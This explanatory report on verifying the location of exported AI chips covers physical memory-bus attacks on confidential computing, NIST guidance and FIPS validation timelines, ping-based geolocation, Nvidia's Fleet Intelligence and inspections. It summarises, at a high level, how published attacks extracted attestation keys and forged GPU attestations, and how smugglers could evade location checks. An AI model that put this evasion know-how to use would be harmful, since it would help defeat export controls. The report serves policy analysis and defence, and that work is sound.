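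Later that month, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the approach to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a newer defence against related software attacks.

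A design choice in the CPUs' memory encryption made all this possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. An observer cannot read the ciphertext but can recognise repeats, which can be enough to reveal a secret. The changing counter in Nvidia's messages to the GPU prevents this problem. Intel's older protection for PCs also avoided it, but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel adopted the weaker method for servers to protect up to a terabyte.

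In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine confidential virtual machine. They then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU work with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

They did this without breaking the GPU. The GPU's report was genuine, but the customer relied on the virtual machine to show that the GPU belonged to the protected system. The researchers told SecurityWeek that confidential virtual machines are "the trust anchor" for Nvidia's scheme, so forging a virtual machine's attestation also undermines the GPU's.

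Intel (2025) said that it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM, because its protection did not cover such attacks. It recommended an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it responded the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an attack by a separate team from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham.

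In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejected the vendors' argument, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection fits how many customers use the technology. Chuang and colleagues broke several blockchain services that had adopted it so that users would not have to trust the operators. But Intel and AMD had published their exclusions, and a large cloud provider with guards, cameras and vetted staff offers the physical security those exclusions assume.

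A vendor may still fix a flaw that falls outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that needed physical access and that AMD also considered out of scope. AMD may have fixed this flaw because it could do so in firmware. By contrast, Intel has indicated, according to Chuang and colleagues, that no microcode update (a change to a processor's low-level instructions) can repair its memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

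Attacks within the threat model have succeeded too. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a 2026 software-only attack that worked every time. It let a malicious cloud host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Moving the server to a guarded building would not stop this kind of attack.

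### When the owner is the adversary

Commercial confidential computing protects a tenant's data from remote attackers and from a curious or malicious operator. In export enforcement, by contrast, the government wants truthful information about a chip from a machine whose owner may want to hide that information and has unlimited physical access to the machine.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade confidential computing is to leave it off, which requires no attack. Confidential mode is optional, the operator controls it, and the GPU runs normally without it. The owner can also disconnect the machine from the network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run a check. Nvidia excludes denial of service from its threat model because a tenant who gets no answer will notice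 and can go elsewhere. A smuggler, however, wants the check to go unanswered. A government would need either legal consequences for failing to answer or a chip that requires a licence to operate.

A server's owner can also install an interposer without hiding it, as a dishonest technician in a cloud data centre would have to, and can reuse the equipment. At the smuggling margins that Epoch AI reports for the H100, a server with eight H100s would bring in $136,000 to $272,000 above the original price. TEE.fail's equipment costs less than 1% of that. The owner can also use an extracted Intel key to sign false statements for other machines until Intel learns of the leak and revokes the key.

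However, TEE.fail extracted a key from a CPU, and Nvidia's identity keys are inside the GPU. Nertney says that Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. TEE.fail as published would defeat a location check that relied on the server's confidential virtual machine, but not one that relied only on the GPU's key. To copy that key, an owner would probably need a firmware flaw or an invasive attack on the package, which would have a good chance of ruining a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Each success would yield only one chip's identity. This is a real obstacle for a small smuggler, but less of one for a state that can afford to lose some chips.

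Some users have responded to TEE.fail by accepting attestations only from processors they know are in secure data centres. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting lists of such processors or verifying machines' locations. This works for a customer who can choose among reputable clouds, but an export agency cannot use it in the same way because it is trying to establish where the chip is.

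### What stronger protection would involve

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) concludes that governance uses would need tamper protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and lists this among the open challenges. Such protection would have to cover at least the server's memory, the keys and the chip package.

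Engineers know that memory needs encryption that varies with each write and checks that detect altered or replayed data. *SecDDR* (2022), a research design, puts a secret key and attestation logic in the memory module so that the processor can authenticate the module and detect tampering on the connection between them. Memory manufacturers would have to build it and CPU designers would have to support it. IDE would not help because it protects the PCIe link, not the connection between the CPU and its memory.

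Keys need storage that resists extraction. A key stored in fuses remains on the chip when the power is off, so a laboratory can in principle take as long as it needs to find it. Alternatively, the chip can regenerate the key at each start from tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits. Designers can also add sensors that detect probing or abnormal voltage and make the chip erase its secrets. These sensors need a battery if they must work while the chip is in storage or transit, and a false alarm would erase the keys that an expensive chip uses to prove its identity.

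Alpay and Alpay try to identify a GPU by timing how quickly different parts of it reach memory, which doesn't require a stored key. The timing pattern stayed almost constant during six hours of heavy use and perfectly distinguished two chips of different models. The test does not show that the method can tell apart two units of the same model. The pattern also isn't secret, and an owner who recorded it might be able to imitate it.

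Tamper-evident packaging requires less of the chip. A seal or coating with a hard-to-reproduce pattern would show an inspector that someone had opened the package, but inspectors are unlikely to reach smuggled chips. Researchers have proposed similar enclosures for separate verification devices.

SPDM, IDE and TDISP define messages and encryption, but neither they nor Caliptra set a required level of resistance to physical attack for the accelerator. General standards for tamper resistance do exist. One is FIPS 140-3, the US government's requirements for cryptographic modules, whose higher levels call for evidence of tampering or an active response to it. A chipmaker could have the block that holds a GPU's keys tested against such a standard, but the result would apply only to that block and would not show whether an owner could bypass it and use the rest of the chip.

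## NIST: guidance, prototypes and validation tests

US trade associations have asked for NIST to review chip security features before Congress requires any of them. NIST cannot license or block exports, but it can publish guidance, build prototypes for others to copy, and run programmes in which laboratories test products against a standard. It has done all three with hardware in or near AI chips, so its record gives some idea of what a review of location verification might produce and how long it would take.

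### Guidance for AI data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST published the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which sets out the threats that such standards would have to address. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for security guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

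NIST already had a threat analysis and a set of security controls for supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson therefore asked how AI data centres differ from supercomputers and what new threats those differences create. They list 14 threats and challenges, ranging from poisoned training data to chips that make arithmetic errors without reporting them.

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware among the most significant threats. It runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, so malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. One weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely and update its firmware. For accelerators, they give two examples. If a GPU does not clear its memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. An attacker can also make a model on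 a GPU much less accurate with a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

The recommendations are less specific. Guo and Tomlinson favour a hardware root of trust, confidential computing and a "zero trust" policy, under which the data centre keeps authenticating every user, device and program. They do not name an attestation protocol, a minimum level of tamper resistance or a test. An operator could cite the draft when asking a chipmaker for a root of trust, but could not use it to judge whether the chipmaker's version is good enough.

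The draft also makes stronger claims for confidential computing than the companies that sell it do. According to the draft, confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated even from data-centre operators. That is hard to reconcile with the TEE.fail attack, published nine months earlier, or with the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. The draft leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate initiative, so physical attacks may get more attention there.

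The draft contains no method for checking where a chip is. It mentions exports only in a remark that continuous monitoring could build trust among users, operators and exporters. NIST's list of planned hardware-security work, last updated in September 2025, has 14 projects, none of which concerns locating chips. One project covers "metering", which here means a defence against chip piracy, not counting the operations a chip performs.

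NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, and the draft gives no date for a final version. NIST also asked about patents, and may require a patent holder to promise a licence, free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, to anyone who needs one to follow the guidance. The promise is meant to bind later owners too. It would limit the extra bargaining power that a mandate gives patent holders, and that power remains a concern with SPDM.

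### Prototypes, and a label for a server's location

NIST was working on the location of servers more than a decade before the Chip Security Act, but for a different reason. Cloud providers move customers' programs between servers automatically, sometimes across borders, while privacy laws may require the data to stay in one country. NIST published a first draft of a solution, *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2012), in December of that year. The final version came from Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, also known as IR 7904. They describe a working system with a cluster of three Dell servers, which NIST built with Intel and the security companies HyTrust and RSA. It works roughly as follows:

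1. While setting up a server, the organisation that runs it stores a hash of a location label, such as "United States", in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. It does this through a channel outside the server's normal operation.
2. A checking service records the same value as the one to expect from that server.
3. Each time the server starts, the TPM adds the label to its measurements of the firmware and the hypervisor.
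4. The server sends the signed measurements to the checking service, which compares them with the expected values. It repeats the check regularly, for example every five minutes.
5. If everything matches and the customer's rules allow the country on the label, the management software may move the customer's program to that server.

If someone moved a server labelled "United States" from Virginia to Malaysia without changing its settings, the TPM would still hold the same label. The check, which runs every five minutes, would keep passing, and the management software would keep treating the server as if it were in the United States. No part of the system measures a distance, a delay or a radio signal, so the recorded location comes only from whoever chose the label.

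Management tools can confirm only that a server's location label is the one the organisation stored. NIST's summary, *Implementing Trusted Geolocation Services in the Cloud* (Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman, 2016), says that the tools use the stored information "to confirm the physical location of the server", which could mislead a legislator into thinking that NIST solved location verification ten years ago.

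The design was reasonable for its purpose because the organisation that ran the cloud chose the labels and had little reason to mislabel its own servers. It mainly needed to stop software from sending a program to the wrong country and to notice if malware had tampered with a server. With an exported chip, however, the owner may be the smuggler. Even if the exporter wrote the label at the factory and the owner could not change it, the label would show only where the chip was supposed to go, which the exporter can already look up in its sales records. Finding out where the chip is now requires a new measurement.

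NIST later included the label in a broader catalogue of hardware protections for servers, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (IR 8320; Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022). In the catalogue, location is one of several "asset tags". Another tag might mark a server as suitable for medical records. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing cloud software, can use these tags to choose a server. The catalogue also describes a key broker, a service that holds the key to an encrypted program and releases it only to a server that has passed attestation. A model developer could protect weights in the same way.

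Staff from Intel, AMD, Arm, Cisco and IBM helped to write IR 8320, and its appendices describe those companies' technology. There is no appendix on Nvidia, so the report is a better guide to the servers around AI chips than to the chips themselves.

Four companion reports describe approaches and prototypes for particular uses. According to NIST's summaries, IR 8320A covers the protection of containers, which are packaged programs that share a server. IR 8320B adds encryption of the containers and rules on access to data. IR 8320C and IR 8320D deal with the identities that machines use to recognise one another, and IR 8320D describes how to protect those identities with confidential computing.

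Prototypes like these show that existing products can work together and give other engineers enough detail to repeat the work, but they do not show how much effort an attacker would need to defeat the result. In a prototype for location verification, NIST could place accelerators at known sites, time their replies over ordinary networks and publish the errors in the resulting location estimates. It could also invite outside teams to try to fake the accelerators' locations.

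### Validation under FIPS 140-3

NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency run a validation programme through which buyers can check whether a product's cryptographic module is secure, which they can't learn from guidance or a prototype. FIPS 140-3 sets the requirements for these modules, meaning the hardware, software and firmware that perform cryptography inside a defined boundary. The boundary may be smaller than the product, and Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server in which the validated module is an internal card. Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, can cover other security functions.

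FIPS 140-3 has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No authentication needed |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Operators authenticate by role |
| 3 | A hard coating or enclosure; the module erases its secrets if someone opens a cover | Operators authenticate as individuals |
| 4 | The module detects intrusion from any direction and erases its secrets at once | Individuals authenticate with more than one factor |

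The overall level can hide differences between areas. For example, NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows that Apple has submitted the key store in its own chips for Level 2 overall but Level 3 in physical security.

To get a module validated, the vendor hires a NIST-accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documentation. The laboratory tests the module and sends a report to NIST. After the laboratory pays a fee, government reviewers examine the report and send back questions until they are satisfied. They then issue a certificate, which normally lasts five years. NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for instance, lists an overall level of 2 and an expiry date in January 2030.

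At least one AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100, has passed FIPS validation. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy Nvidia used, reports that the chip received certificate #5446 at Level 2. The announcement gives no date, but *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec, dates certificate #5445 to 28 July 2026 and #5461 to 5 August, so Nvidia almost certainly received its certificate between those dates.

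An archived copy of NIST's list of modules being tested at laboratories, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, shows that the H100 had been listed since 22 February 2024, so validation took about 29 months. Nvidia released the H100's confidential computing to all customers that same month. By the time the H100 was certified, Blackwell had succeeded its generation and Rubin was next. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power added worldwide each quarter grew about ninefold over those 29 months.

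The certificate covers only the part of the GPU inside the boundary, and Corsec does not say which part that is. A buyer would have to check the module's security policy, the public document that defines what the laboratory tested.

Level 2 also provides little protection against a chip's owner. It requires that tampering leave evidence, which helps a federal data centre that can inspect its own GPUs but not an agency looking for smuggled ones. A higher level would make the keys harder to steal, but even at Level 4, FIPS 140-3 does not test whether the location a chip reports is true.

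Other accelerators may follow, but none is identifiable on NIST's public lists. In late November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* named 225 modules at laboratories, and its list of modules in process named another 174. Neither list included an Nvidia or AMD data-centre GPU, or an entry identifiable as one of Google's or Amazon's AI chips. The closest was AMD's Versal, a family of reconfigurable chips with some AI uses. Absence from the lists is weak evidence that a chip is not being validated, because vendors can choose not to appear, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

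Nvidia has also submitted the Platform Security Controller in Vera, the CPU that it pairs with Rubin GPUs. Nvidia uses that name for a security engine embedded in some of its hardware. The module reached NIST on 21 August 2026, waited 22 days for a reviewer and spent at least 51 days in review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It was no longer visible on NIST's list on 24 November. Nvidia may have received a certificate, withdrawn the module or asked NIST to hide the entry.

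### How long vendors wait

Vera's short wait suggests that the queue at NIST has shrunk. In an October 2025 talk from the testing industry, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the programme had about 15 people for 236 modules. It had issued seven validations that August and September. According to sec-certs, an Amazon security engine that joined the queue in May 2025 waited 301 days for its first status change, and an Intel networking module that joined in June waited 250 days.

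On the list of 24 November 2026, only 12 modules were waiting for a reviewer. Eight had waited less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, perhaps because of an unpaid fee. Every module in review had entered it on or after 30 July. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the wait for a review at close to two years, but this appears to describe the earlier backlog.

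Much of the delay now seems to occur at the laboratories. More than two-fifths of the modules on NIST's November list of those being tested had been on it for over a year, and a few dated from March 2024. These dates are a rough guide, because NIST offers the list as a marketing service and does not know when a laboratory will finish. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months. ABI Research gives the same range and says the cost can easily exceed $200,000. Nvidia can afford that, but the process takes longer than bringing out a new generation of chips.

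To speed up validation, NIST issued interim certificates in 2024 after a less rigorous review and made them valid for two years instead of five, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains. Lawlor judged that this had not shortened the waits much. A tight statutory deadline for testing chip security features could lead NIST to make its reviews less rigorous again, which would give anyone relying on the results less assurance.

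### Federal purchasing

Federal agencies are legally required to use validated modules when they protect sensitive data with cryptography, though national security systems have separate rules. FIPS 140-3 does not require Nvidia to have its products validated. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. Keyfactor says that new federal business now depends on an active FIPS 140-3 certificate. Nvidia obtained the H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate less than two months before the September change.

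The rule covers an accelerator only when an agency relies on the accelerator's own cryptography. An agency that rents H100s with confidential mode switched off could probably use unvalidated GPUs, because other modules in the server and the network encrypt its data.

Guidance can also become binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives two examples. Federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use, require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Some purchases also require SP 800-161, which covers supply chains. Wiley Rein expects that agencies may write SP 800-239 into contracts in the same way once NIST finishes the draft.

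Purchasing rules have an advantage over a mandate on every exported chip because they start with customers who want the feature, and because an agency can usually change a contract more easily than Congress can change a law. If a chipmaker puts the same circuits into every unit, other buyers get the feature too.

Federal purchasing is a poor route to location verification, however, because a federal agency knows where its own servers are. An agency that rents cloud servers may want proof that they are in the United States, but it can require that in the contract and send auditors to the building. Like the large cloud companies, it would have little reason to pay for the feature. Federal purchasing could plausibly spread the protected identity keys and attestation that a location check needs without creating demand for the check itself.

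### From start to publication

| Work | First public step | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 7904, location labels | Draft, December 2012 | Final report, December 2015 | 3 years |
| IR 8320, server hardware security | Draft white paper, April 2020 | Final report, May 2022 | 25 months |
| SP 800-239, AI data centres | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | First draft, July 2026 | 12 months, to a draft |
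| FIPS 140-3 validation of the H100 | Laboratory listing, February 2024 | Certificate, July or August 2026 | About 29 months |

The two finished reports must have taken longer than the table shows, because work on them began before the first drafts appeared. NIST (2015) announced the final IR 7904 almost exactly three years after the first draft, and the prototype used products already on sale. DMTF finalized SPDM 1.4 only five months after releasing a public draft, but it was revising an existing protocol.

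None of the work in the table would have fit within the six months that the Senate's Chip Security Act would allow before requiring location verification. Judging by SP 800-239, NIST could probably publish a draft threat model for location checks within about a year. A documented prototype would more likely take two or three years. Certification would take longest, because NIST would have to write a requirement and a test method for location before a laboratory could start testing a chip.

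## Ping-based location verification: a feature without an agreed standard

Most proposals for locating exported chips rely on timing a chip's signed reply to a landmark server. Researchers have used timing to locate ordinary internet machines for two decades, and Nvidia now offers a tool that does something similar for its GPUs. But no standards body has published a specification for using this method on AI chips, so whoever runs a check decides what counts as passing.

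### How a reply becomes a distance

The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, as in the Caliptra example, and the chip signs it with its identity key. The server checks the signature and records the time $t$ between sending the number and receiving the reply. Because the signal has to travel out and back, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $v$ is the signal's speed.

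Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to roughly 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland coast is further. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China. But it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, because both have territory inside the 400 km circle around Singapore. Each additional landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be inside all of them.

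The chip is usually much closer than the limit because packets take indirect routes and wait in routers, the CPU has to pass the message to the GPU, and the GPU takes time to sign it. The round trip to a chip 25 km away takes only a quarter of a millisecond in fibre, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the other 3.75 are overhead. Each further millisecond adds 150 km to the limit at the speed of light. If the GPU took another 10 milliseconds to sign, the limit would grow to 2,100 km and would no longer exclude Hainan. The server could subtract the signing time, but only if the chipmaker had established a minimum that no owner could get below.

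Near some borders, a ping check allows almost no time for network or processing delays. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. Assuming the signal travels at the speed of light, a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply in less than 0.87 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is on the opposite shore.

An owner can delay a reply, which only widens the circle of possible locations, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. Alpay and Alpay therefore call timing one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one could come from Shenzhen or from a congested data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

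This seems to conflict with a warning in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) that owners could use private fibre to shorten reply times and make their chips appear to be somewhere else. Both claims can be true, depending on how the server converts time into distance. If it assumes that replies travel at the speed of light, the circles it draws are large, and a faster cable can't make it exclude a chip's true location. The server can draw smaller circles by using the delays that are typical of the region. For instance, past measurements might show that ordinary traffic taking 20 milliseconds has rarely come from more than 1,000 km away. But a direct private cable could carry a reply from Hainan to Singapore in about the same time, and the server would wrongly exclude Hainan.

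The signature prevents a closer machine from answering for the chip. A proxy in Singapore, for example, would have to forward the random number to the real chip and wait for the answer. Ordinary ping messages lack this protection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes how attackers can make such replies seem faster as well as slower, and so fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres of the place they choose.

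Ping-based verification assumes that the identity key stays in the chip. If the owner of a GPU in Shenzhen copied its key to a small device in Singapore, the device would pass every check, and more precise timing would not reveal the fraud. The server's CPU is another weak point, because most GPUs can't run the network protocol themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design document with no named author, specifies that the CPU should only relay messages the GPU has signed and should never be able to sign one itself.

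### Evidence on accuracy and cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made an early case for the method in a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three ways to locate a chip:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3–100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals |
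| Nearby radio transmitters, such as phone masts | 50–500 m | Insecure protocols; usually needs an antenna |
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise; needs well-placed landmarks |

GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. Brass and Aarne favoured timing because it was the hardest of the three to fake and probably needed no new hardware. They estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, but expected moderately and highly advanced attackers to be able to manipulate it.

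Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published in August 2026, estimate higher costs, with firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a fleet of a million chips, even the top of that range is $12.50 per chip a year, so landmark servers are unlikely to make the method unaffordable.

Tests on ordinary networks show that precision depends heavily on the landmarks. In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay located rented GPU servers with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a server with an Nvidia B200, the nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 km of it. Combining measurements from 168 devices placed the server within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. For an older V100 server with landmarks further away, the result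 was accurate only to within 270 km. In a sparser test with 30 landmarks and a server in Sofia, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

A 169th device in the B200 test reported an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded it after comparing it with the others. An enforcement system would need better assurance of where its landmarks are.

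In the B200 test, the devices timed a connection to an open port on the server. The GPU neither received nor signed the timed messages, so the test measured only the network. Most other research has the same limitation. *GeoFINDR* (2025) located cloud machines to within 22.1 km at best, even when the provider lied about their location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar results with 450 in the United States. The US result comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which adds signatures to the pings and still finds the location when some participants lie.

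An older test measured more directly how often a check gives the wrong answer, which a regulator can't learn from precision in kilometres. *Securing Internet geolocation*, a 2018 blog post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes how researchers surrounded each web server's claimed location with three measuring points. In about 200 trials, they accepted no false locations and rejected 2.4% of true ones. Even if all 200 trials had involved false locations, accepting none would be consistent with a real error rate of up to about 1.5%. At a 2.4% rejection rate, each round of checks on a million correctly placed chips would wrongly reject 24,000 of them.

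There is little evidence from accelerators that sign their own replies. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful prototype on H100s, but they call it rudimentary and give no error rates.

The most thorough policy assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen used four criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability) to judge physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four. They concluded that a central ping-based system, with inspectors to follow up its leads, would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

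Feldgoise and colleagues also think that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it may not be enough near China's borders. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

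### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which is free and open source, as optional software for data-centre operators. Nvidia promotes it for viewing all of an operator's GPUs in one place, monitoring their health, and checking their integrity with cryptography, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald say that Nvidia runs the servers to which those delays are measured.

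On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These customers could then verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audited them. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, or about 1% of the AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

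Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, no list of covered models and no penalty for operators who refuse. It also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H100 can sign attestation reports for confidential computing, so this may be a software limit that Nvidia could lift.

The chip industry's public position had been much more sceptical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and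 didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia now requires its own customers to use a tracking tool, which makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible in general. But those customers install the software and mostly have no reason to defeat it. A smuggler could leave it off, and Nvidia has published no test of how well it resists tampering by an owner.

Unlike large cloud companies, some server suppliers may have a commercial motive to adopt Fleet Intelligence. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. Sellers may welcome location checks if licences would otherwise come more slowly or not at all.

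Proposals differ on who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give the job to chipmakers, who already control the firmware and the keys. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, because a chipmaker that reports diversion is reporting on its own customers. Nvidia's changing count of the chips at Megaspeed shows why outsiders might want to see the underlying measurements.

### Operators' objections

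Some data centres are air-gapped (not connected to the internet), often because they handle sensitive data, so their chips can't answer a remote server. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says these sites could have periodic on-site audits instead. This is reasonable for a few known sites. But if any buyer could claim the exemption, smugglers would claim it too, so a regulator would have to approve each site in advance. Operators of connected sites would also have to let incoming pings through their firewalls, which normally block them.

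Chips in transit or in a warehouse have no power, so they can't respond to pings either. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method would miss diversion at this stage. The US government has used ordinary trackers to cover part of the gap. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials had secretly placed them in selected shipments. A rule could also set a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery. If a chip missed the deadline, it would be too late to stop the shipment, but investigators would know which buyer to question.

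A chip may also stop responding to pings for legitimate reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, about 4,500 chips in a fleet of a million would stop responding each year because of ordinary failures. Operators would need a way to report broken, sold and stored chips, and inspectors would need to check some of those reports, because a smuggler could falsely report missing chips as broken.

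Ping-based checks could also raise false alarms. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes sending about 20 pings per check and keeping only the fastest reply, since brief congestion can delay a reply but not speed it up. It also proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days. If each check wrongly failed 2.4% of chips at random, only about 14 in a million would fail three checks in a row. In practice, the failures wouldn't be random. A bad route can last for days and affect every chip in a building, so the same operators would keep failing. But that pattern would help investigators, because a network fault slows replies from all the chips at a site, while a theft affects only the missing ones.

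An extracted key is harder to guard against, as the physical attacks on confidential computing showed. The operator of the landmarks could at least check for responses from two places under the same identity.

Even precise location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Stricter location checks might push some buyers from smuggling to renting, so governments need other tools to address remote access. In November 2026, as part of new rules on remote access, the US BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that auditors compare the computing capacity cloud companies provide with their customers' declared needs, a measure they rate as moderately effective.

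### Inspections as the alternative

A government can also send someone to look. An inspector visits the data centre with a list of serial numbers, checks a random sample of chips, and compares the results with export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this and several other methods that they think could be in place within about a year:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
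| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Ping-based checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are judgements, and "high" doesn't mean hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more costly.

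Inspectors can also be deceived. According to the 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case, smugglers used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

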